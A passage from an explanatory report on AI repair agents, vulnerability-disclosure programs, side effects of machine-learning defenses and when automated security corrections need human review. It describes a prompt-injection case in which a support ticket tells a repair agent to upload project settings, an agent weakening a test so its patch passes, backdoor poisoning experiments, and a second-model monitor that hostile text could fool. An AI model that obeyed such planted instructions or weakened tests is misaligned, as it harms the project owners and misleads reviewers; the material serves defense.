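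These agents and systems used models from 2025. Current models are much stronger, so their patches are probably right more often. Some patches will still be wrong, because even a stronger model has to infer what the program was supposed to do from the code and tests, which sometimes don't make it clear.

### Current repair tools

Google DeepMind's repair agent, CodeMender, has contributed security fixes to widely used open-source software. Google DeepMind (2025) reported 72 such fixes in six months, including some to projects with as many as 4.5 million lines of code. People reviewed the fixes before submitting them. The figure shows that CodeMender can produce patches good enough for demanding maintainers, but not how many patches it wrote in total.

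In July 2026 Google began offering a preview of CodeMender to business customers. Poireault (2026), in *Google Makes CodeMender Available as Managed AI Security Agent*, explains that CodeMender builds a working attack and runs it in an isolated environment controlled by the customer to check whether a suspected flaw is real. It then delivers a tested repair for developers to review. A second model checks whether the repair follows the organization's rules and preserves the program's main functions. This check should catch some changes in behavior that the tests miss, but the second model can also make mistakes.

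OpenAI launched Daybreak, a program to help developers build secure software, in May 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Anthropic's largest effort, Project Glasswing, began in April 2026 and has mostly focused on finding flaws, although the company includes patches with its reports when it can. For a small company, cost may matter as much as skill. A research director at Trail of Bits told Cybersecurity Dive that a firm might spend $50,000 to $75,000 on a search with Claude and find only minor bugs. Trail of Bits develops a free competitor, so the estimate is not neutral.

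### When finding outruns fixing

In Project Glasswing, Anthropic and its partners search important software for flaws with the company's Mythos model. Anthropic reports flaws in open-source projects to the maintainers, who look after the code and are often volunteers, and keeps a public ledger of the results. Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck reviewed the ledger as it stood on 2 November 2026. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, gives Garrity's breakdown:

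| Status in the ledger | Findings |
|---|---|
| Fixed | 217 |
| Reported to maintainers, not marked fixed | 4,866 |
| Not yet reported | 193 |
| Duplicates | 1,654 |
| Withdrawn | 419 |
| Total | 7,349 |

Anthropic counted another 30,617 findings that weren't in the ledger. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that Anthropic's total grew by 11,813 between 8 September and 2 November, while the number marked fixed grew by 15.

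VulnCheck's review undercounts repairs. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, compared it with Anthropic's own dashboard, which lists 629 flaws that maintainers have patched. VulnCheck counted only the 217 of these marked "fixed" in the ledger. By the dashboard's figures, maintainers have repaired about 12% of the 5,087 flaws reported to them, compared with about 4% by VulnCheck's, so most still have no known repair. Cornelißen also points out that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and advertises its products at the end of the review.

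Maintainers say many of the reports aren't worth the time they take. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the file-transfer tool curl, received 45 from Anthropic. Of the 34 in VulnCheck's review, 19 weren't vulnerabilities, six were real but minor, and nine were still awaiting a verdict. Maintainers also complain about the severity ratings. In an analysis that Cornelißen cites, Claude rated 91.5% of flaws as high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. Since late October, curl has accepted reports of minor and moderate flaws only in public, because it was receiving so many.

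These results are hard to reconcile with Anthropic's claim that 94.2% of findings are real. This is partly because the figure covers only the 6,376 findings that outside security firms had checked, about 17% of the total. It also counts duplicates as real, along with flaws that maintainers have decided not to fix. curl is a single project, and years of testing have probably removed most of its serious flaws, so the reports may be more useful to other projects.

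Anthropic puts the bottleneck earlier, in its own checking. Its *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that the company had found more than 29,000 possible flaws but that people had reviewed only about 6,000. Anthropic therefore lets projects ask for reports that nobody has reviewed. Its *OSS Scanner* says the service is for projects that already keep up with serious reports. VulnCheck objects that sending unreviewed reports moves the checking from Anthropic to the maintainers.

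Both sides seem right, because most of the 37,966 findings are waiting for Anthropic, and most of those that have reached maintainers are waiting for the maintainers. Google's *This Week in Open Source for November 13, 2026* (2026) describes the same problem across open-source software, where automated tools write code and search for flaws faster than maintainers can review the results. Google has responded by attaching repairs to reports. *From finding to fixing* (Kilian and Ingram, 2026) announced that Google's long-running fuzzing service, OSS-Fuzz, would use CodeMender, because finding more flaws adds to maintainers' work. That should help, but a maintainer still has to work out whether each patch is correct or only plausible, and the contest results suggest that this takes the most effort.

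Maintainers seem more likely to fix flaws that were carefully checked before being reported. Cornelißen runs a small search for flaws that verifies each finding and includes a reproducible demonstration in each report. It has reported 120 flaws in 15 projects, and maintainers have fixed 80% of them. However, this is Cornelißen's own project, its sample is tiny compared with Anthropic's, and its method would be slow at that scale.

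From January 2027, maintainers will have less time to fix the flaws Anthropic reports to them. Anthropic will normally publish serious flaws 30 days after reporting them and others after 45, instead of 90 days for both. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) explains that different models increasingly find the same flaws, so a flaw is unlikely to stay secret for three months. The argument is reasonable, since an attacker with a good model may find the flaw too. But with shorter deadlines, the support company may read about a vulnerability in one of its libraries before an update exists. It would then have to contain the risk, for example by turning off the affected feature, or patch its own copy of the library.

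### What a repair agent should be allowed to do

A repair agent reads a lot of text written by strangers. Bug reports, comments in downloaded code and error messages can all contain instructions aimed at the agent. In a machine-learning project, the training data can too. Suppose a support ticket crashes the program that prepares tickets for training, and the agent opens the ticket to find out why. If someone has written in the ticket that the fix is to upload the project's settings to a certain web address, the agent may do it, because language models can't reliably separate the material they work on from the instructions they should follow.

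Training can't rule this out, so the company should limit what the agent can do:

| Task | What the agent needs | What to withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Find the cause | Read access to one project | Other projects, customer data beyond the failing example, and passwords |
| Reproduce the fault | A temporary machine | Internet access and the live database |
| Write the patch | Permission to change the affected code | Permission to change the tests, the release gates or its own settings |
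| Submit the patch | Permission to propose a change | Permission to approve or release it |

Blocking the agent from changing the tests also prevents an honest mistake, because an agent whose goal is to make all the tests pass can meet that goal by weakening one. If a repair needs a new test, the agent can propose it separately.

Some of these limits interfere with repairs. An agent without internet access can't download an updated library to test, so the company has to supply approved versions from its internal store. Splitting the work between two programs also helps. One reads the bug report and runs the hostile input but holds no credentials. The other can submit changes to the project but receives only the finished patch and never follows instructions inside it. An attacker who takes control of the first program can then do little more than propose a bad patch.

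The second program's credentials should give access to only one project and expire quickly, so that a thief would gain far less from them than from the credentials of Hugging Face's conversion bot.

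## Checking a correction and deciding when a person must review it

When a repair agent can only propose changes, someone else must decide whether to accept them. The same decision comes up whenever software masks a phone number, retrains a model, rebuilds a file or replaces a password. People can't review every change closely, so the company has to decide which checks software can run alone and which changes a person must review.

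### Four checks

Before accepting a correction, the company should check that:

1. the risk is gone from the component in the form in which it will run
2. the component still does its job
3. no other risk has grown
4. the company can undo the change.

For three corrections to the support assistant, the checks might look like this:

| Check | Masked tickets | Retrained assistant | Replaced password |
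|---|---|---|---|
| Risk gone | People search a sample of the final export for missed details | An extraction test on the quantized file finds nothing | The database rejects the old password |
| Still works | Order numbers and software versions are intact | Answers to saved requests are as good as before | Every service in the inventory can log in |
| No other risk | Pseudonyms don't reveal who a customer is | Other customers' data is no easier to extract | The new password has no extra permissions |
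| Can be undone | The originals are in restricted storage | An earlier version without the leak is ready to run | The company can issue another new password |

The first check has to test the component in the form customers will use, because a model that passes an extraction test at full precision can still output the targeted text after quantization. The test should also differ from the one that guided the correction, because software that revises a correction until it passes a test may satisfy only that test, as many of the repair agents' patches did.

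In the second check, an overall score can hide damage. If 5 of 1,000 saved requests concern a rare billing fault, an assistant that gets all five wrong loses only half a percentage point. Scoring each type of request separately is safer.

The fourth check conflicts with erasure, because the company could undo the deletion of Dana's tickets only if it kept them. It could stop using the tickets while it runs the other checks, then delete them permanently. The GDPR normally allows a month to act on an erasure request, which should leave enough time.

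### When fixing one risk raises another

The third check is the easiest to skip because nobody has reported the other risk. The clearest measured case comes from image classifiers, which an attacker can fool by making changes to an image that are too small for a person to notice. Adversarial training counters this by training the classifier on altered images. *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples* (Song, Shokri and Mittal, 2019) measured how this training affected privacy on CIFAR-10, the set of small photographs used in several experiments above.

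| | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on altered training images | 0% | 96.08% |
| Correct on altered new images | 0% | 46.61% |
| Correct on unaltered new images | 95.01% | 87.25% |
| Accuracy of the best membership attack | 57.43% | 75.67% |

The attacker's advantage over the 50% accuracy of random guessing grew by a factor of about 3.5. The defended model resisted changes to images it had trained on far better than changes to new ones, so an attacker could infer whether an image was in the training data by altering it and checking how confident the model remained. Even an attack that altered nothing was right 74.89% of the time. Privacy got worse as the defense got stronger. When Song and colleagues trained the model to withstand changes only a quarter as large, the best attack was right 66.54% of the time.

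Duddu, Szyller and Asokan (2023) conjecture in *SoK: Unintended Interactions among Machine Learning Defenses and Risks* that most side effects of a defense on other risks come from overfitting (doing better on training data than on new data) and memorization. To predict a side effect, they look for a factor that both the defense and the other risk depend on. For example, adversarial training should raise the risk of membership inference because it widens the difference between a model's behavior on training records and on other records, which membership inference exploits. Differential privacy should lower that risk because it narrows the difference.

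These predictions matched most of the published results that Duddu, Szyller and Asokan surveyed. But a defense and a risk can share several factors that lead to opposite predictions, so an expert has to judge which factor matters most. The method is therefore more useful for choosing what to test than as a substitute for testing.

The survey also covers side effects of the corrections described in earlier sections. Removing outliers to get rid of poisoned data can expose other records through the privacy onion effect. It can also remove too many records from minority groups, since these often look like outliers. Differential privacy can reduce accuracy most for those groups and can make a classifier easier to fool with altered inputs.

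### Side effects in language models

Side effects are also common in language models. *One Risk Down, Another Up* (Meng, Cong and colleagues, 2025) tested 32 models that had been given a defense against harmful content, bias or privacy leaks, and compared each with its original on risks that the defense did not target. Of 166 comparisons, 128 (77.1%) showed a statistically significant change. The untargeted risk grew in 83 of these and shrank in 45.

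Chance alone would produce only about eight significant results in 166 tests at the usual 5% level. But even a small change could be significant if it was consistent across the five runs of each model that Meng and colleagues compared. One of the increases in privacy leakage was only 3.75%.

Some changes were large, and they depended on the model. After unlearning with NPO, one of the methods described earlier, the share of harmful requests that the model failed to refuse rose by 35.2% for a 1-billion-parameter Llama model but fell by 12.4% for an 8-billion-parameter one. Fine-tuning the smaller model on math problems for the same number of steps lowered the share by 5.8%, so further training alone doesn't explain the increase.

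A weak test can miss a correction's side effects. In one Mistral model, a defense against harmful content did not change how the model responded to direct requests for private information, but researchers trying to extract email addresses from the Enron collection succeeded 60.1% more often than with the original model. If the company tests only by asking the assistant for a customer's phone number, it could miss the same kind of leak.

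### Testing interactions with Amulet

Amulet, a free Python library, helps teams measure these effects. It combines attacks, defenses and measurements for eight risks in one framework, so a team can apply a defense against one risk and then run an attack that exploits another (Waheed, Duddu and Szyller, *AMULET*, 2025). The risks include poisoning, model theft, membership inference and discrimination.

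In one experiment, the researchers tested whether differential privacy also protects against backdoors. They fine-tuned a Llama model with 3 billion parameters to classify the sentiment of text and poisoned some of its 67,349 training records. This table shows how often the trigger worked:

| Poisoned records | No defense | Differential privacy, ε = 8 | Differential privacy, ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
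| 67 | 98.9% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| 673 | 99.95% | 54.7% | 50.2% |
| 3,367 | 100% | 97.3% | 98.6% |

Private training limits each record's influence, which stops a few poisoned records from teaching the model the trigger, but thousands of similar ones can still teach it together. Private training would therefore appear to stop backdoors in a test with only 67 poisoned records and to do nothing in a test with only 3,367. It also reduced the model's accuracy by up to 2.0 percentage points at ε = 8 and 7.6 points at ε = 1.

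A defense against one risk doesn't always affect another. In Waheed and colleagues' tests, removing outliers made a model less accurate but had no clear effect on how easily someone could copy it. The effect of adversarial training on copying varied between datasets. The company therefore has to run these tests on its own model instead of relying on a published table.

Amulet can't yet test two defenses together if both act during training, as adversarial training and differential privacy do. *Combining Machine Learning Defenses without Conflicts* (Duddu, Zhang and Asokan, 2024) proposes a quick way to predict whether two defenses will work together. It predicts a conflict if the later defense removes a weakness that the earlier one relies on, or overrides its changes. For example, some companies plant a harmless backdoor in a model as a watermark, so they can prove that a copy is theirs.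 A tool that removes backdoors could also remove the watermark.

On 30 previously unstudied combinations of defenses, the method's balanced accuracy was 86%, compared with 36% for the simpler rule of using defenses at different stages of the pipeline. The method does well for a check that takes no computation, but it would still be wrong too often to replace a test on an important model.

Testing for many side effects also creates false alarms. If the company runs 20 tests, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. The company should repeat a failed test on new data before rejecting a correction.

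### When acting without review is cheaper

Even a correction that passes every automatic check may be wrong. A person might notice the mistake, but a review costs money and leaves the risk open for longer. The choice depends on six quantities:

- p, the chance that the alert and the correction are both right
- H, the harm if the correction is wrong
- q, the share of wrong corrections that a reviewer catches
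- R, the cost of the review
- L, the loss for each hour that a real risk stays open
- t, the delay in hours.

If the system acts at once, the expected cost is (1 − p)H. With a review first, a wrong correction gets through only when the reviewer misses it, but the company pays for the review and the delay. The expected cost is then

(1 − q)(1 − p)H + R + pLt

Acting without review is cheaper when the first cost is below the second, which simplifies to

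q(1 − p)H < R + pLt

The left side is the harm that a review would prevent, and the right side is what the review would cost.

Suppose a scanner finds the ticket database's password in a public file, and a filter marks some tickets as poisoned a few days before the next training run. The figures below are illustrative. The third column covers moving the suspect tickets into quarantine instead of deleting them.

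| | Revoke the password | Delete the tickets | Quarantine the tickets |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | 95% | 70% | 70% |
| H | $2,000 | $50,000 | $500 |
| q | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| R | $50 | $400 | $400 |
| L | $500 | $5 | $5 |
| t | 4 hours | 48 hours | 48 hours |
| Harm that review prevents, q(1 − p)H | $80 | $12,000 | $120 |
| Cost of review, R + pLt | $1,950 | $568 | $568 |
| Cheaper choice | Act at once | Review first | Act at once |

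Revoking a password by mistake stops the assistant for an hour or two, but a stolen password can do damage every hour it still works. Deleting genuine tickets could permanently remove the company's only examples of some problems. Waiting two days would do little harm because no model is training on the tickets yet, so the best plan is to quarantine them immediately and have a person decide later whether to delete them.

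The rule leaves out the possibility that a reviewer will reject a good correction, which is a further reason to act at once when the risk is urgent. It also leaves out possible variation in the hourly loss, since an attacker who finds a password may use it within minutes.

### When p is unknown

The chance p is lower than the precision of the alerts, because the correction can be wrong even when the alert is right. If 90% of alerts about the company's code are real and 62% of the patches that pass the tests are correct, as with one of the repair agents in the previous section, p is about 56%. p can be far lower for a rare fault, as in the scan of a model site where 2% of alerts were real.

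The company may not know p, but it can calculate how high p would have to be. Rearranging the rule, acting without review is cheaper when

p > (qH − R) / (qH + Lt)

With the figures above, this threshold is 43% for revoking the password and 98.4% for deleting the tickets. A scanner that has confirmed a password works is almost certainly right more than 43% of the time. Showing that a poison filter is right more than 98.4% of the time would take a lot of evidence.

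Past corrections can provide that evidence. If people have carefully reviewed 50 similar corrections and found no mistakes, the company can be 95% confident that p is at least 0.05^(1/50), or about 94%. That is enough for the password but not for the deletion, which would need about 187 correct results in a row. This record applies only to similar cases. An attacker who knows how the filter works could write tickets that make it flag genuine ones.

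### When the harm is permanent

The rule compares average losses, which makes sense for decisions that come up hundreds of times. It is much less useful when one mistake could destroy the only copy of a dataset or endanger a patient, because later gains don't make up for the loss. Setting H very high gives the right answer in most of these cases, since the harm that review prevents then outweighs almost any delay. A simpler policy is to forbid the system from making irreversible changes on its own, whatever its confidence.

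Waiting can also cause permanent harm. Once the assistant has given Dana's number to a stranger, the company can't take it back. If both acting and waiting could do lasting damage, software should contain the risk at once with a reversible measure, such as filtering the output or disabling a search tool. A person can then review the permanent correction while the delay does little harm.

### Do reviewers catch mistakes?

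The 80% in the examples assumes an attentive reviewer. In practice, people often accept an automated recommendation without examining it enough, which is called automation bias. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested this in a simulated flight task in 1999. Participants with a very reliable but imperfect computer aid missed events that it failed to point out, and they sometimes followed its wrong advice even though other instruments contradicted it. Participants without the aid did better at monitoring.

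Too many warnings cause alert fatigue, in which people stop giving each warning proper attention. Van der Sijs and colleagues found in a 2006 review that doctors overrode 49% to 96% of drug safety alerts. Some of those overrides were surely right, because many alerts don't matter for the patient. But a doctor who is used to dismissing alerts may also dismiss an important one, and an engineer who approves software changes all day could make the same mistake.

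Reviewers of AI-written code face a similar load. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief had told them to double their output with AI. The data cover 196,212 code changes proposed between January 2024 and April 2026. The number of changes grew by a factor of 3.1 and the number of reviewers by only 1.5, so the load on each reviewer doubled.

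| Share of code changes with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any review by a person | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a person | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |

The typical reviewer commented on about three changes a month throughout, while approvals without comment roughly doubled. This suggests that reviewers' capacity for detailed review hardly grew, and that they looked at most of the extra work more quickly. A reviewer can still read a change carefully and approve it without comment, so the figures don't show exactly how much attention fell.

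Quality didn't visibly suffer. The share of changes that developers later reversed fell slightly, and AI-written changes didn't lead to noticeably more bug fixes. Perhaps the automated reviews caught what people used to catch, or perhaps the human reviews had never caught much. But He and colleagues point out that these measures miss many defects, and a security flaw can stay in a program for years before anyone reverses the change that caused it. The study also covers only one company, which was unusually enthusiastic about AI. It is good evidence that review capacity runs out, but it doesn't measure q.

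A low q matters more for some corrections than for others. With the earlier figures, reviewing the ticket deletion is worthwhile even if the reviewer catches only 4% of mistakes. For a routine patch with a 10% chance of being wrong, a harm of $2,000 and a review cost of $150, review is worthwhile only if the reviewer catches more than 75% of mistakes, even if delay costs nothing.

The company can measure q by adding known mistakes to the reviewers' queue, with a safeguard that keeps them from going live. If a reviewer catches 14 of 20, the best estimate is 70%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 46% to 88%. The company therefore needs many planted mistakes to tell a good reviewer from a mediocre one.

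A shortage of reviewers also lengthens the delay t. If 30 corrections arrive each working day and people can review 20, 200 will be waiting after four weeks. A new correction would then wait two weeks, and the harm from that delay could exceed the benefit of reviewing it.

### Full review, sampling and a second model

The company can have people review everything, review a random sample, or ask a second model to choose what people should see. Suppose it makes 1,000 corrections a month and 50 are wrong. A careful reviewer catches 80% of mistakes and a hurried one 30%. The second model flags 70% of the wrong corrections and 5% of the right ones. With these illustrative figures, the results would be:

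| Method | Reviews by people | Mistakes caught |
|---|---|---|
| Careful review of everything | 1,000 | 40 |
| Hurried review of everything | 1,000 | 15 |
| Careful review of a random 10% | 100 | 4 |
| Careful review of what a second model flags | About 83 | 28 |

Having people carefully review every correction catches the most mistakes, but few companies have the staff to do it. Reviewers who rush to keep up catch fewer mistakes than a second model and a few careful reviewers would, and they cost far more.

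The company can estimate p, how often the system is wrong, by reviewing a random sample, although the sample catches very few mistakes directly. If reviewers find four mistakes in 100 reviews, the error rate is probably between about 1% and 10%. That estimate is precise enough to justify revoking passwords automatically but not deleting tickets.

A second model is a useful check only if its mistakes differ from those of the system it checks. Two models trained on similar data may overlook the same fault. If the second model flagged only 20% of the wrong corrections, people would catch 8 of the 50. Text inside a component might also trick both models in the same way. The company should therefore have people check a random sample of what the second model approves, as bc2's developers did with their critic.

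The methods work best together. People should review every irreversible or high-harm change, and a second model can check the rest. Reviewing a small random sample will show whether that arrangement is still safe. He et al. similarly recommend deciding in advance which changes may skip human review and tracking which code people no longer read.

### What the law requires

Some systems need human oversight regardless of the decision rule. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, reject or reverse its output, and stop it. The article mentions automation bias, so having an inattentive person approve outputs is unlikely to be enough.

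Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout a high-risk system's life. Where appropriate, the system's security measures must address poisoned data, tampered models, inputs designed to cause mistakes and attacks on confidentiality. Neither article requires a person to approve every security correction.

These duties don't apply yet. In June 2026, the European Parliament adopted changes to the Act that extended its deadlines. The main deadline is now 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, which include hiring, credit scoring and law enforcement, and August 2028 for other high-risk systems, mainly AI in products that already need safety approval (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*). The duties themselves are unchanged. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the amendments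 mostly postponed the rules for high-risk systems and left their underlying problems in place.

An ordinary support assistant probably isn't high-risk, though one that helps decide who gets a loan could be. The Act's transparency rules have applied since 2 August 2026, so the company must tell customers when they are dealing with an AI.

Some decisions are legal judgments, and software can only supply evidence for them:

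| Legal question | Evidence from software |
|---|---|
| Is this information personal data? | Details that could identify someone, and other records that match them |
| Must the company report a leak? | Which records leaked, when, and how many people they concern |
| Must it erase Dana's data, or may it keep some for a legal claim? | Every place where her data is stored |
| Is the remaining chance of extracting her data "insignificant"? | Test results and the smallest leak the test could detect |
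| Has a correction changed a high-risk system enough to need a new assessment? | Test results from before and after the change |

Some of these judgments have a deadline. Under the GDPR, a company must normally notify the authority within 72 hours of learning of a personal data breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. The company should therefore send the evidence to its lawyers while engineers are still working on the correction.

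### How developers handle privacy risks

Developers are often unsure what the law expects. *We are not Future-ready* (Klymenko, Meisenbacher and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 25 AI developers in Europe, held between June and August 2024. Most knew of many protections, but few used any beyond familiar ones such as anonymizing data. Seven named cleaning the data as the most effective protection. Some considered differential privacy the "gold standard", while others found it hard to balance privacy against usefulness.

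Several developers doubted that unlearning was reliable or practical. One called it a "last resort", and another said that by the time a company needs it, "the damage is already done". That view fits the evidence from the unlearning experiments.

The 25 developers also disagreed about which risks were most urgent, ranking the same five in 23 different orders. Attacks such as membership inference came last on average, partly because they require skill and seemed uncommon. A company that relied on its developers' instincts might never run such an attack on its own model, and its other checks could miss a leak that the attack would reveal.

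The interviews are more than two years old, so practice may have changed, and the sample was small and highly educated, with 13 holders of doctorates. Fourteen of the developers wanted clearer regulations, standards or guidance, and 11 wanted better tools for finding privacy risks and testing protections. Libraries such as Amulet and PrivacyGuard partly meet the need for such tools.
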